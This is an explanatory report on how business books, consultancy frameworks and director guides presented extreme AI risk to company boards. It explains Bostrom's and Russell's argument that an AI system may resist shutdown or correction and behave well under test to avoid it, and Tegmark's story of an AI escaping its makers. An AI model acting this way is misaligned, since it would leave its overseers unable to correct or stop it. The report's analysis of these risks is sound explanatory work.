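# How management books, consultancies and director education presented AI risk to company boards, 2015–2026

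## What do boards do, and which AI concerns had to reach them?

Since about 2014, some artificial intelligence researchers have warned that advanced AI systems might escape human control, with results as bad as human extinction. Over the same period, AI became a regular subject in the books, consultancy reports and courses that teach company directors about technology. Boards have formal power over the companies that build and use AI, and can refuse a budget, halt a project or dismiss a chief executive. Whether a board would use that power against such a danger depends partly on whether anyone has described the danger to it, and how.

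The term "extreme AI risk" refers to three dangers. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Mass-casualty misuse covers cases such as a terrorist group using AI to help design a pathogen. Business writers also use "existential" in a different sense, for anything that might bankrupt a firm.

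### What a board does

A board of directors oversees a company on behalf of its shareholders and leaves the daily running to managers. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Principles of Corporate Governance* (2015), which governments revised in 2023, is the main international standard and lists the board's duties. The board guides strategy and approves budgets and large purchases. It appoints the chief executive, monitors their performance and replaces them if necessary. It is responsible for the integrity of the accounts. It also oversees risk, which includes deciding what kinds of risk, and how much, the company will accept in pursuit of its goals (its "risk appetite") and how the company will manage the risks its operations create.

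Most directors serve part-time. The *2025 US Board Index* (2025), an annual count by the recruitment firm Spencer Stuart, covers the large American listed companies in the S&P 500. Their boards had 10.7 members on average, and 86% of directors were independent, meaning roughly that they had no job in management and no close business ties to the company. Boards met 7.1 times a year on average, down from 8.1 in 2015. In *2025 Inside the Public Company Boardroom*, Sikora (2025) reported survey figures from the US National Association of Corporate Directors showing that independent directors' time had risen from under 250 hours a year to over 300 within a decade. Directors of public companies who answered Spencer Stuart's *Director Pulse Survey* (2024) put it at 242. These figures amount to roughly six to eight working weeks a year, which must cover AI as well as the accounts, executive pay,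 acquisitions and the search for the next chief executive.

Directors also depend on other people for their information. The OECD acknowledges that directors without a management job do not typically see what the company's key managers see. It proposes giving them access to people such as the head of risk and the internal auditor, and to outside advisers at the company's expense. In practice, much of what a board knows about a technical subject comes from management's papers, and the rest from what its members have learned elsewhere. Their own careers often do not help much with AI. Of the independent directors in the S&P 500, 31% are current or former chief executives and another 28% come from finance. Business books, consultants' reports and directors' courses fill some of that gap.

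### How a risk reaches the boardroom

Boards hand detailed work to committees. Every S&P 500 board has an audit committee, which oversees financial reporting, internal controls and the auditors, but Spencer Stuart found a separate risk committee on only 11% of those boards. Regulation explains most of these risk committees, since 57% of financial companies had one in 2025, compared with 1% of information technology companies. Smaller companies have fewer committees. Nearly half of the companies in the Russell 3000, a much broader American index, had three or fewer, typically for audit, pay and nominations, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Board Practices and Composition in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500* (2025). So outside banking and insurance, a new technical risk is likely to come before the audit committee or the full board. In the S&P 500, 59% of audit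 committee chairs have a financial background.

Risks that reach the board have usually passed through enterprise risk management, a company-wide process for listing, rating, assigning and monitoring risks to the company's objectives. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US standards agency NIST, divides the process into six steps: establish the context, identify the risks, analyse them, prioritise them, respond, and keep monitoring. The company records each risk in a risk register, with its likelihood, its impact, the person responsible for it and the controls against it.

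For example, if employees keep falling for fraudulent emails, the security team adds to its own register the risk that an attacker could trick a member of staff, get into the network and take customer records. The team estimates how likely such a breach is and how much damage it would do, names an owner and writes down a response. Risk officers then collect registers from across the company, merge similar entries, convert the ratings to a common scale and decide which risks to report to the next level up.

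In the sample company-wide register that Quinn and colleagues print, this risk ranks first of ten. It is classed as an "operational risk", the risk of loss from failed processes, people, systems or outside events. Its likelihood and expected damage to reputation are high, and its financial impact is low to medium. The owner is the chief information security officer, who is to update the staff training, introduce a phishing exercise and improve the email filters. A short list of the top risks then goes to the executives and the board. By then the breach is one line among many, because cybersecurity is only one of dozens of risk types that a company combines, as Quinn, Ivy and colleagues (2025) point out in *Staging Cybersecurity Risks for Enterprise Risk Management and Governance Oversight*. A committee member who reads that line can ask whether the training is working and who has checked.

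This arrangement makes sense for a breach, because breaches are common, companies have some idea what they cost, and there is an obvious person to put in charge. But the sample register measures impact by the effect on the company's own finances, reputation and mission, so harm to outsiders counts mainly when it would also hurt the company.

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, publishes the three lines model, which sets out who manages a risk and who checks that work. In the breach example, the first line is the managers who run the email system and handle customer data, and they own the risk. The second line is the security and compliance specialists, who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is the internal auditors, who test independently whether the training and the filters work, and who answer to the board. The IIA says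 the second line is never fully independent of management. Internal auditors are therefore the only people inside the company whose view of a risk is not shaped by management, but this helps the board only if the auditors understand the subject.

According to its *Statements of Position* (2026), the IIA first published the model in 2013 and issued its latest revision in July 2026, with boards now the main audience. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, found the core structure unchanged. Marks, commenting on the revision in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the second line has become so broad that it might include almost anyone. Information security, for example, both designs controls and advises on them. He is unsure what board decision the model would change. Still, the model was available throughout 2015–2026, and anyone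 who wanted to put AI risk before a board could use these committees, registers and lines.

### The warning as it stood around 2015

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued at length that machines may come to exceed human ability in almost every field, and that the outcome could well be disastrous unless someone first solves the problem of controlling them. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a young American non-profit, released an open letter that thousands of people eventually signed, including many leading AI researchers. The signatories asked for research into making AI reliable and beneficial. The word "extinction" does not appear in the letter, and loss of control came up in an attached list of research priorities, alongside employment and liability law. A business writer who read only the letter would have seen a very mild version of the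 concern.

The most compact technical statement came from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, in a short essay of November 2014. Put together with Bostrom's book, it gives an argument in four steps:

1. Someone builds a very capable system, one that is good at finding ways to reach an objective, including ways its designers never thought of. Capability does not bring good aims with it. Bostrom held that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal.

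2. The objective is slightly wrong. Suppose that *n* variables describe the state of the world and the objective mentions only *k* of them, with *k* smaller than *n*. Russell's point was that an optimiser will often push the variables left out to extreme values. The simplest case is a fixed budget on which all *n* variables draw: the plan that scores best spends everything on the *k* that count and nothing on the rest. If clean air or human safety is among the rest, the system can meet its objective perfectly and still do terrible damage. Misalignment is the general name for this, an AI system pursuing aims that its developers or users did not intend.

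3. Resistance to correction turns out to be useful for almost any objective. A system that someone has switched off achieves nothing further, and a system with a new objective achieves less of the old one. Plans that prevent either will therefore score higher, whatever the objective is, and a strong enough optimiser will tend to find them. The argument needs no malice and no instinct for survival. Bostrom added that good behaviour under test would be weak evidence of safety, since a system that people could still shut down would also score best by behaving well.

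4. The harm is large, because the ability that made the system useful also makes it hard to stop, and because the neglected variables may include things that people need in order to live.

Many experts were unconvinced, and most of them disputed the first step. The roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in 2014 that people were mistaking progress on narrow tasks for progress towards machines with intentions. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, compared the worry to fretting about overpopulation on Mars. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, polled fellows of the main American AI society. Of the 80 who replied, 92.5% thought superintelligence was more than 25 years away or would never come. Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe answered that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous.

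A director in 2015 had good reasons to think the matter remote. But the second and third steps are claims about what happens if such a system exists, so a distant date doesn't weaken them. They also give reason to doubt the method boards rely on for most technical risks, which is to specify what the product should do, test it, and correct what goes wrong.

### Developers and deployers

What a board could do about the argument depends on whether its company is a frontier AI developer or a deployer. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose models. Most companies are deployers, which use AI that others have made.

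At an AI developer, the danger comes from the product itself, and the board can decide whether to train a larger model, how much to spend on safety work first, and what would make the company hold back a release. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, write that this requires a named owner for each risk, board-level oversight of how senior managers take risk decisions, and an audit function that can challenge those managers. The company first needs a risk tolerance, a level of risk it commits not to exceed. Their example is a chance of no more than 10% a year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to set such limits, as in aviation, where the US regulator allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. When they wrote, no AI developer had stated such a tolerance.

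A supermarket chain's board, by contrast, cannot change how a model was trained, but it can ask what the company's AI agents have access to, whether staff can stop them, and what safety testing the supplier has published. It can also choose a different supplier. Beyond that, it has little influence on existential risk. The OECD says directors are not expected to resolve major environmental and societal challenges through their duties alone. Whatever the law on directors' duties may add, that seems a fair starting point for a supermarket, though it is a much weaker excuse for a company whose own product is the source of the danger.

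There are a handful of frontier developers and many thousands of deployers, so people writing for directors in general have good reason to write for deployers. It is therefore less significant when a guide to buying software does not mention extinction than when advice to a developer's board does not. The two groups overlap a little. Deployers are the developers' customers and sometimes their investors, and the average independent director in the S&P 500 sits on 2.1 public company boards.

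### Three kinds of text and four outcomes

Directors could learn about AI from business books, consultancy reports and director education. Books have room for a whole argument, while consultancy reports also advertise the firms' services. Director education, meaning the guides, toolkits, courses and certificates written for board members, is the most direct route of the three. The evidence is mostly in English, and some directors' associations share their guides only with members, so the public record probably understates what directors learn from them. The texts also show only what directors were offered, which may differ from what they remembered.

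What a text did with an extreme AI risk can come out in four ways. The examples in the table are invented.

| Outcome | What a director finds in the text | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absorbed | The risk with its mechanism and scale, and something for the board to do about it | "An AI system with a faulty goal could block its own shutdown and cause mass casualties; require an independent shutdown test before each release." |
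| Considered and set aside | The risk, and a reason for not dealing with it | "Some scientists fear that AI will escape human control, but no single retailer can affect that, so we leave it to governments." |
| Diluted | The word or a nearby harm, without the mechanism or without the scale | "AI is an existential threat to any bank that adopts it too slowly." |
| Left out | No mention of the risk | "The board's AI risks are bias, privacy, security and copyright." |

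To classify a text, a reader first checks for any trace of the risk. If there is none, the author left it out. If there is a trace and the author gives a reason for putting the risk aside, even in a single sentence, the author considered it. If there is no such reason, the reader decides between "absorbed" and "diluted" by checking whether the text includes both the mechanism and the scale, and whether it gives the board a task.

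Some texts will not fit a single label. A text might describe the risk in full but give the board neither a task nor a reason to set the risk aside. Such a text is neither "absorbed" nor "diluted", and it is better to describe it than to force a label on it. A long book can also have two labels, one for its chapter on superintelligence and another for its advice to managers. The labels do not rank the texts by quality. For the board of a company that deploys AI, a good reason to set the risk aside may be sounder advice than a task that achieves nothing.

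## What did business books tell managers about superintelligence?

Most of the AI books available to managers between 2014 and 2026 explained how to make money with the technology. A few argued that it could end in catastrophe, and their publishers sold those books to executives too. Five prominent titles are about using AI or adapting to it: *The Second Machine Age* (2014), *Prediction Machines* (2018), *Human + Machine* (2018), *Competing in the Age of AI* (2020) and *Co-Intelligence* (2024). Four others are about the danger: *Life 3.0* (2017), *Human Compatible* (2019), *The Coming Wave* (2023) and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

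### The books about using AI

Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee of MIT published *The Second Machine Age* six months before Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. They mainly wanted to explain how digital technology makes societies richer while leaving many workers behind. Runaway machines come up in the last of fifteen chapters, in a few pages on the "singularity" (the supposed moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours) and on films like *The Terminator*. Brynjolfsson and McAfee say they don't know what to make of such scenarios, and that the technology has a long way to go. Because they give a reason, though a thin one, the book counts as "considered and set aside". getAbstract's summary of the book for busy executives rates the section on the future below the rest. Speaking about jobs and skills to WBUR (2014), a Boston radio station, Brynjolfsson rejected slowing technology down: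 "The answer is to speed up our adaptation to it."

*Prediction Machines*, by the University of Toronto economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, starts from the textbook idea that when something gets cheaper, people use more of it, and the things used with it become more valuable. AI makes prediction cheaper. The book defines prediction broadly as filling in missing information, such as whether a card payment is fraudulent. Judgment then becomes more valuable, because someone still has to decide what each outcome is worth. The economists' school, Rotman School of Management, promoted the book as an alternative to analysts who "cower in fear" or promise an impossibly sunny future. McKinsey Quarterly's *The economics of artificial intelligence* passed the idea on to executives and called it "brilliantly simple".

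The three economists knew about the warnings. In the copy of their book that O'Reilly carries online, the first note to the second chapter cites a 2014 newspaper article by Stephen Hawking, Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, who wrote that creating AI might be the last event in human history unless people learned to avoid the risks. The closing chapter, *Beyond Business*, opens with Elon Musk's alarm about AI. *Does Prediction Machines Predict Our AI Future?* (Kotlikoff, 2019) collects the economists' answers to five worried questions. They say that there will still be jobs, that inequality may grow, that whether a few companies end up controlling everything "depends", and that some countries will trade privacy for advantage. Their answer to "Will the world end?" is that the reader still has time to read the book.

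This joke contains the book's argument that the danger is too distant to matter to a manager now. The book therefore also belongs under "considered and set aside". In *Prediction Machines*, a review on the Bayesian Investor Blog, Peter (2019) found that the book's dismissal of Bostrom showed an incomplete understanding of his claim.

Gans wrote more about the question outside the book. In a 2017 post on his blog Digitopoly, *Can a superintelligence self-regulate and not destroy us?*, he wrote that nobody had yet raised a serious objection to the control problem, and offered one himself. He used Bostrom's example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which seizes all the world's resources to do so. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) then set out a formal model. In it, the paperclip AI lacks the power to seize everything and can get that power only by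 switching on a second, stronger AI. The paperclip AI could not control a more capable AI, just as people could not control it, so it may do better to leave the second AI off.

A simplified version of the argument shows when it holds. Let *v* be the number of paperclips the first AI can expect if it leaves the stronger AI off, *V* the number if the stronger AI gathers resources and hands them over, and *q* the chance that it does hand them over. If it doesn't, the first AI gets nothing. Switching on the stronger AI is worthwhile only if *qV* is greater than *v*, so the first AI should leave it off when *q* is close to zero. But if *V* is a thousand times *v*, leaving it off is better only when *q* is below one in a thousand, which means the first AI must have almost no control over its successor. The argument also fails if an AI can add to its own abilities without creating a separate agent.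 Gans claims the result only for "certain architectures", and in 2017 he described the idea as preliminary.

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb also took general AI seriously when writing for fellow economists. In their introduction to a 2019 academic volume, they cited Bostrom and noted that computer scientists and philosophers had stressed that machines equaling or exceeding human intelligence were feasible.

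*Human + Machine*, by Paul Daugherty and James Wilson of the consultancy Accenture, is about dividing work between people and AI. They condensed it for *Harvard Business Review* as "Collaborative Intelligence" (July–August 2018). There they respond to the fear that AI will replace workers by arguing that companies will need people to train the systems, explain their results and keep them working safely. These people include safety engineers, who try to foresee unintended harm, for example from an industrial robot that must recognise the people standing next to it. This version is "diluted" because it keeps the idea of unintended harm but reduces it to the scale of a factory floor.

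*Competing in the Age of AI*, by Marco Iansiti and Karim Lakhani of Harvard Business School, leaves out the danger of superintelligence. It mentions "strong AI", meaning machines that reason like people, only to say that a company can transform itself without it. Its chapter on ethics covers bias, security and the power of large platforms. The book's main advice is to take employees out of the critical path of operations, as the Chinese finance company Ant has done. Ant's software approves the loans, and people design and supervise the software. This is excellent for growth, since people are slow, but it also gives staff fewer occasions to step in, which moves the company a little closer to loss of control. The book gives managers no way to weigh the growth against that risk.

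Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, wrote *Co-Intelligence* after ChatGPT had appeared, when he could not treat superintelligence as remote. He explains the paperclip example in his second chapter, and one of his closing scenarios has machines surpassing people at everything. He spends most of the book on other subjects because, he argues, concentrating on apocalypse leaves the future to a few dozen executives and officials and takes away everyone else's sense that their own choices about AI matter. He too considers the risk and sets it aside, but he has a better reason than distance. The publisher's blurb, on mio.now's *Co-Intelligence* page, is blunter and promises to cut through the noise of evangelists and "doom-mongers". IADS's *Co-Intelligence, living and working with AI* (2024), a review for the department-store trade, praised the practical focus and Mollick's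 four rules for working with AI, including remaining the "human in the loop", which in an office means checking the output.

### The books about the danger

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, begins *Life 3.0* with a story that reads almost like a business case. A secret team inside a company builds an AI called Prometheus. The AI earns money on an online marketplace for small tasks, then produces films, then runs a string of technology firms, until the team can take over the world. Tegmark later considers how Prometheus might escape the team, for example by persuading a member to help. As in Bostrom's book, the AI could be dangerous without being malicious.

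Tegmark's book reached business readers. Penguin quotes the *Financial Times* reviewer Clive Cookson, who thought it might draw in even people who believe AI is overhyped. But the work recommended in the book is for scientists. A reviewer for *The Times*, quoted by Penguin Random House, credited Tegmark with a consensus that AI researchers should work on "digital chains" strong enough to hold a superintelligent machine.

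In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell expands his argument of 2014 and proposes a different way to build AI. Engineers would give a machine no fixed objective. They would design it to serve what people want while leaving it uncertain about what that is. A small example shows why the uncertainty helps. A robot called Robbie is about to book a hotel for its owner, Harriet, and estimates that the plan is worth something between −40 and +60 to her, with every value equally likely. It has three options:

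- Book at once. The average value is +10.
- Switch itself off. The value is 0.
- Propose the plan and let Harriet switch it off if she dislikes it. There is a 60% chance that she likes the plan, and in those cases it is worth +30 on average, so the value is 0.6 × 30 = +18.

Robbie does best by letting Harriet decide. If it were certain that the plan was worth +10, it would gain nothing by asking her and would lose its reason for leaving the off switch alone. The result assumes that Harriet judges her own interests well, and it gives engineers no method for building that kind of uncertainty into a large neural network. A developer's board could still make good use of it by asking management what the company's models do in tests when they have a chance to avoid being switched off. Russell himself addresses mainly researchers and governments.

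Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, was leading another start-up when he published *The Coming Wave* with Michael Bhaskar. The main danger in the book is that AI and synthetic biology will spread until a small group, or one person, can kill enormous numbers of people. Suleyman's answer is "containment", the ability to monitor, limit and if necessary shut down a technology. He calls the debate about superintelligence a red herring that distracts from what nearer systems will be able to do. But he closes with ten steps, which include technical safety research, outside audits and new forms of company. In the step on business, he describes how he and his colleagues tried and failed to give DeepMind an independent governance structure inside Google. The book counts as "absorbed" for mass-casualty misuse because a director can learn from it how the harm could happen, how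 large it could be and what to try.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, make the bleakest case. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* they argue that developers grow AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers rather than writing out the systems' aims, so nobody can be sure what aims result. A system trained to be helpful might pursue something only loosely connected with helping people, and they argue that one far more capable than humanity would use up what people need to survive. They want an international treaty to halt the development of more capable systems. Their argument implies that the board of an AI developer should stop its company's work on such systems, but they do not believe that one company stopping would save anyone.

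| Book | Where extreme AI risk comes up | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *The Second Machine Age* | A few pages of the last chapter | Considered and set aside: a long way off |
| *Prediction Machines* | Part of the last chapter | Considered and set aside: there is still time |
| *Human + Machine* (magazine version) | Only as safety at work | Diluted |
| *Competing in the Age of AI* | Nowhere; the ethics chapter covers other harms | Left out |
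| *Co-Intelligence* | Part of chapter 2 and a closing scenario | Considered and set aside: it takes away people's agency |
| *Life 3.0* | Most of the book | Mechanism and scale, but the work is for researchers |
| *Human Compatible* | The whole book | Mechanism and scale, but the work is for researchers and governments |
| *The Coming Wave* | The whole book | Misuse absorbed; superintelligence set aside |
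| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | The whole book | Mechanism and scale, but the work is for governments |

Most authors who wrote for managers had met the argument about superintelligence, and several answered it, so ignorance explains little of this. The greater difficulty was combining practical advice with an explanation of how control might fail. Authors who gave managers immediate steps to take said little about the latter, while Tegmark, Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares explained it at length but left the work to people other than managers. Of the nine books, only Suleyman's goes some way towards doing both, perhaps because he had taken part in the meetings himself.

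### Which books won prizes

The shortlists for the *Financial Times* award for the best business book of the year, given since 2005, are a rough guide to what serious business readers noticed. With six titles a year, they included 78 books from 2014 to 2026. Until 2022, the shortlisted books mainly about AI or automation were about work. *The Second Machine Age* was shortlisted in 2014, Martin Ford's *The Rise of the Robots*, on mass unemployment, won in 2015, and Daniel Susskind's *A World Without Work* was shortlisted in 2020. *The Coming Wave*, shortlisted in 2023, is the only one of the 78 whose main purpose is to warn that AI could contribute to a catastrophe.

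Books about AI then won the Financial Times Business Book of the Year award three years in a row. The 2024 winner was Parmy Olson's *Supremacy*, which Modern Diplomacy's *Supremacy by Parmy Olson* (2024) described as the story of a personal and commercial battle for dominance in AI. Stephen Witt won in 2025 with a book about the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Schroders, then the award's sponsor. On 2 December 2026 the prize went to Sebastian Mallaby for *The Infinity Machine*, whose subtitle includes the words "the Quest for Superintelligence". Talking Biz News' *Mallaby becomes first two-time winner of FT Business Book of the Year* calls it a portrait of the visionary behind Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis. Mallaby talked with Hassabis for more than thirty hours, according to *Sebastian Mallaby Wins the Financial Times Business Book of the Year*, from his employer, the Council on Foreign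 Relations.

Superintelligence had moved from the last chapter of one business book to the cover of another that judges named the best. But the judges were rewarding stories about founders and rivalries. Such stories can teach directors something important, such as how competition pushes AI developers to hurry, without telling them what to ask for at the next board meeting.

The award is a poor measure of what managers use. *The Second Machine Age* was the only strategy book in the sample to reach a shortlist, and none of the books by Tegmark, Russell, or Yudkowsky and Soares did. Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out within the eligibility period for 2025, but publishers have to submit their books, and the shortlist doesn't show whether this one was submitted. Five Books, which interviews the prize's organiser Andrew Hill every year, said the 2023 list also included one or two useful books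 for people who run a business. In 2024 Hill told Roell, the site's editor, that there had been a "flurry" of business books on AI. A couple made the longlist, and one made the shortlist.

### What the management magazines printed

The publisher of *Harvard Business Review* also published the books *Prediction Machines*, *Human + Machine* and *Competing in the Age of AI*. Several of the magazine's best-known articles on AI mention more powerful machines only to set the subject aside. Andrew Ng's "What Artificial Intelligence Can and Can't Do Right Now" (November 2016) opens with a joke about AI taking over the world, then gives executives the rule of thumb that if a person can do a mental task with less than a second of thought, a company can probably automate it. In "The Business of Artificial Intelligence" (July 2017), Brynjolfsson and McAfee wrote that machines with general intelligence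 were still far off. The risks they listed were hidden bias, answers that are right only on average, and errors that are hard to trace.

The article version of *Competing in the Age of AI* (January–February 2020) described strong AI as science fiction. Eric Siegel's "The AI Hype Cycle Is Distracting Companies" appeared on 2 June 2023, three days after hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Siegel, a machine-learning consultant, worried that talk of human-level AI would distract companies from ordinary, profitable projects.

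*MIT Sloan Management Review* came a little closer in March 2017, with "The Jobs That Artificial Intelligence Will Create" by Wilson, Daugherty and Nicola Morini-Bianzino, all of Accenture. In their survey of large companies, fewer than half of respondents had high confidence in the safety of their own AI systems. The article treated this as a reason to hire people to monitor those systems. That is sensible advice for a company deploying AI, but it assumes that the monitors will be able to find and fix problems, which Bostrom and Russell had questioned.

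### Do the reasons still hold in late 2026?

The most common reason for setting superintelligence aside was that it was far off, and this reason has aged worst. Peter guessed that *Prediction Machines* was about the next five or ten years. Eight years on, AI models work through long software projects as agents with little help, and they have solved mathematical problems that had defeated people for decades. They are still unreliable at some ordinary office work, so they do not beat people at everything. But a manager who had relied on "a long way to go" would have planned badly. Russell compared the problem to a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. No one would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take.

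The prediction argument was largely correct but still gave false comfort. A language model's basic training does consist of predicting the next piece of text. But when a program carries out whatever the model predicts a good engineer would type next, the prediction becomes an action. Kotlikoff complained in 2019 that the argument lacked a definition of AI clear enough to support calling it "tools for prediction and little else". Peter found the weak point in the second claim, that only people supply judgment. He wrote that, with enough data, an AI could predict what a person would say after thinking carefully about the situation, and much of judgment would then become prediction too. Developers now do something similar when they train one model to predict which of two answers people will prefer and use those predictions to train another.

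The economists' framework could have shown managers the central problem of misalignment. Suppose a bank must accept or decline card payments. A fraud costs it $200, and wrongly turning away an honest customer costs $10. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the bank should decline when 200*p* is greater than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is above about 4.8%. Now suppose that whoever set up the system left out the cost of turning away honest customers. The system then declines every payment with any chance of fraud, which is nearly all of them. This result is absurd even though the predictions are perfect. Russell's argument about variables missing from an objective has the same structure. A bank would notice within the hour and fix the setting, but the extreme version of the risk begins when people can no longer notice and fix the error.

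The third reason was that jobs were the nearer problem. A director with about 240 hours a year has to set priorities, and unemployment was easier to see coming than extinction. But the two concerns overlap, because an AI that can do most people's work is also the very capable system in the first step of Bostrom's and Russell's argument. Kotlikoff cites an example from *Prediction Machines*, the mining company Rio Tinto, which already had more than 70 driverless trucks and wanted to dig, load and ship iron ore with no people involved. According to Kotlikoff, *Prediction Machines* also reassures readers worried about employment that people will always be needed to police the machines. As an answer about safety, this assumes that people will be able to control the machines, which the warnings dispute.

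Mollick's reason is the strongest, at least for most of his readers. A retailer's managers can decide how their staff use AI, and they gain little from worrying about a danger that other companies create. Mollick describes the alternative as a future that a few dozen executives and officials settle among themselves. That description is less reassuring for the directors who oversee some of those executives.

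## What did consultancies count as AI risk before ChatGPT?

Consultancies first dealt with AI risk by helping clients with compliance. A bank that wanted to use machine learning, for example, had to show its auditors and regulators that someone was responsible for it, and the large consulting and accounting firms sold help with that. These firms wrote mainly for executives and risk managers. Directors had separate toolkits, such as the World Economic Forum's.

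There was little guidance on AI risk in 2017. That year the accounting and consulting firm KPMG held workshops in London with internal auditors from five large British companies. According to KPMG's *Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), the group looked for a clear framework of AI risks and controls, found none and wrote its own. KPMG also polled more than 120 internal auditors at its conferences, and over 80% were not confident about how their companies governed AI. By 2021 most of the big consulting firms had a framework, with similar lists of risks that usually covered bias, privacy, security, unreliable performance and decisions that nobody could explain.

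### Where the list came from

Much of what consultancies counted as AI risk before ChatGPT came from banking. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve and another supervisor issued guidance on the models banks use to estimate, for example, the chance that a borrower will default. The Federal Reserve's version, a letter numbered SR 11-7, defines model risk roughly as the harm that can follow when people make decisions using wrong or misused model outputs. *The Finance Team's 6-Step Guide to AI Model Risk Management (SR 11-7)*, from the software vendor Kognitos, divides the requirements into sound development, independent validation and governance.

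A bank lists a loan model in an inventory and rates how much damage the model could do. People who did not build the model check its data and reasoning. Managers limit its use, and someone watches for a drop in accuracy.

McKinsey's *Derisking machine learning and artificial intelligence* (2019) shows that the consultancy saw little need to change its existing checks. American regulators had already told banks that the 2011 guidance was broad enough to cover machine learning. McKinsey's model-testing arm modified 12 of the 25 elements in its checklist and added six, including bias, interpretability (whether people can understand why a model gave a result) and a check on models that keep adjusting themselves in use. The article attributes the extra risk in machine-learning models solely to their greater complexity.

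In one McKinsey example, an institution used software that automatically generates and tests possible inputs for a model. The resulting model found that certain sequences of letters in a product application predicted fraud. McKinsey called the result completely spurious and attributed it to the algorithm maximising its performance score. This is a small version of the problem that Russell and Bostrom described. McKinsey's remedy was for people to check the inputs, or at least the process that produced them. That works well when people can understand the inputs and the model only produces a score.

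Other items came from data protection law and cybersecurity. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018. Deloitte's *AI and risk management*, a report for financial firms published that September, pointed out that the regulation can oblige a firm to explain a fully automated decision to the customer it affects. KPMG's group organised its framework around COBIT, a standard scheme for governing a company's IT, and listed 17 categories, 78 risks and 106 controls. Many of the controls, such as access rights, activity logs and approval for system changes, were familiar to IT auditors.

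Deloitte, whose own framework listed more than 60 risks, argued that firms would mostly face existing risks in unfamiliar forms, and few completely new ones. This was a reasonable thing to tell an insurer in 2018. It also meant that most risks on the list already had a law or a department to deal with them, while extreme AI risk had neither.

### McKinsey's five sources of risk

The best-known version for general managers is McKinsey's *Confronting the risks of artificial intelligence*, from April 2019. It names five places where things go wrong:

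- **Data.** A hospital removes a patient's name from one part of a medical record but leaves it in the doctor's notes.
- **Technology.** A financial institution's compliance software missed trading problems because its data feeds no longer included every trade.
- **Security.** Fraudsters combine harmless-looking marketing, health and financial data to create false identities.
- **"Models misbehaving".** A model gives biased or unstable results, or turns someone down for a loan and leaves them no idea what to do about it.
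- **Interaction between people and machines.** The operator of a heavy vehicle does not realise that the system needs overruling, or reacts too late.

The article uses "misbehaving" to mean producing bad output. Nothing in it suggests misalignment, such as a model pursuing an aim of its own or obstructing people who try to correct it. The fifth item is closer to loss of control, since a person who could step in fails to do so, but the cause is inattention and the result is an accident at work or on the road.

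In the article, McKinsey warns of disasters: a faulty medical algorithm could cause deaths, and an enemy could feed disinformation to a military AI system. But it covers only "first-order consequences", meaning harm caused directly by developing AI, misapplying it (by accident or on purpose) or mishandling its data. It excludes job losses and "second-order" effects, such as doctors losing their diagnostic skills.

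McKinsey's limit to first-order consequences does not explain why extreme AI risk is missing. If a developer built a system that escaped human control, the harm would come directly from developing it, which meets McKinsey's definition of first-order. Leaving out lost skills also matters, because people who can no longer do a job will struggle to tell when a machine is doing it badly. KPMG took that risk more seriously. Its group wanted companies to keep a way of working without the AI system and enough expertise to check its results.

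Most of McKinsey's practical advice comes from two banks. At the first, a European bank, the chief operating officer gathered leaders from the business, IT, security and risk departments to rank the bank's AI risks. Poor or biased product recommendations came unexpectedly near the top. The leaders then worked out when staff had to see a recommendation before the customer did, for example in case the customer had just lost a relative. Data scientists had to log their code, training data and settings. The executives sponsoring a model had to plan what the bank would do if the model's accuracy drifted or conditions suddenly changed.

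These fallback plans went into the bank's regular risk review, where the board's risk committee could see them. The committee also periodically reviewed the whole programme for new risks. This routine is sensible, but it leaves directors checking plans that managers have already made. It also depends on the board having a risk committee, which is rare outside finance.

The second bank wanted to know how a machine-learning model made decisions about customers' credit, so it banned the most complex and opaque types of model and accepted that the simpler ones predicted less well. This is the boldest step in the article, because the bank gave up some of the technology's value to keep understanding it. The board of an AI developer could apply the same principle to a model it does not understand, but it would have to give up much more of the technology's value.

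The article ends with the promise that companies with good controls can avert an "existential crisis that could bring the organization to its knees". The crisis is a threat to the company's survival, and the article does not mention the survival of humanity.

### How to rank the risks

Two years later, *Getting to know—and manage—your biggest AI risks* (Buehler, Dooley and colleagues, 2021) expanded McKinsey's list into a grid. The six types of risk are privacy, security, fairness, transparency and explainability, safety and performance, and third parties. A team checks each type in six contexts, from the training data to the company's insurance contracts.

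To decide which risks to deal with first, they borrowed the Hand formula, a test for negligence from the American judge Learned Hand. Under this test, a company that takes no precaution is negligent if preventing the accident would have cost less than the accident's probability multiplied by the loss it would cause.

Their example is a maker of self-driving trucks that worries about migrating herds on the road. Without a model to predict the herds' movements, it expects 20 collisions a year. If five are fatal and cost $4 million each, and the other 15 cost $100,000 each, the total is $21.5 million. Gathering the data and building the model would cost $10 million, so the company should do it.

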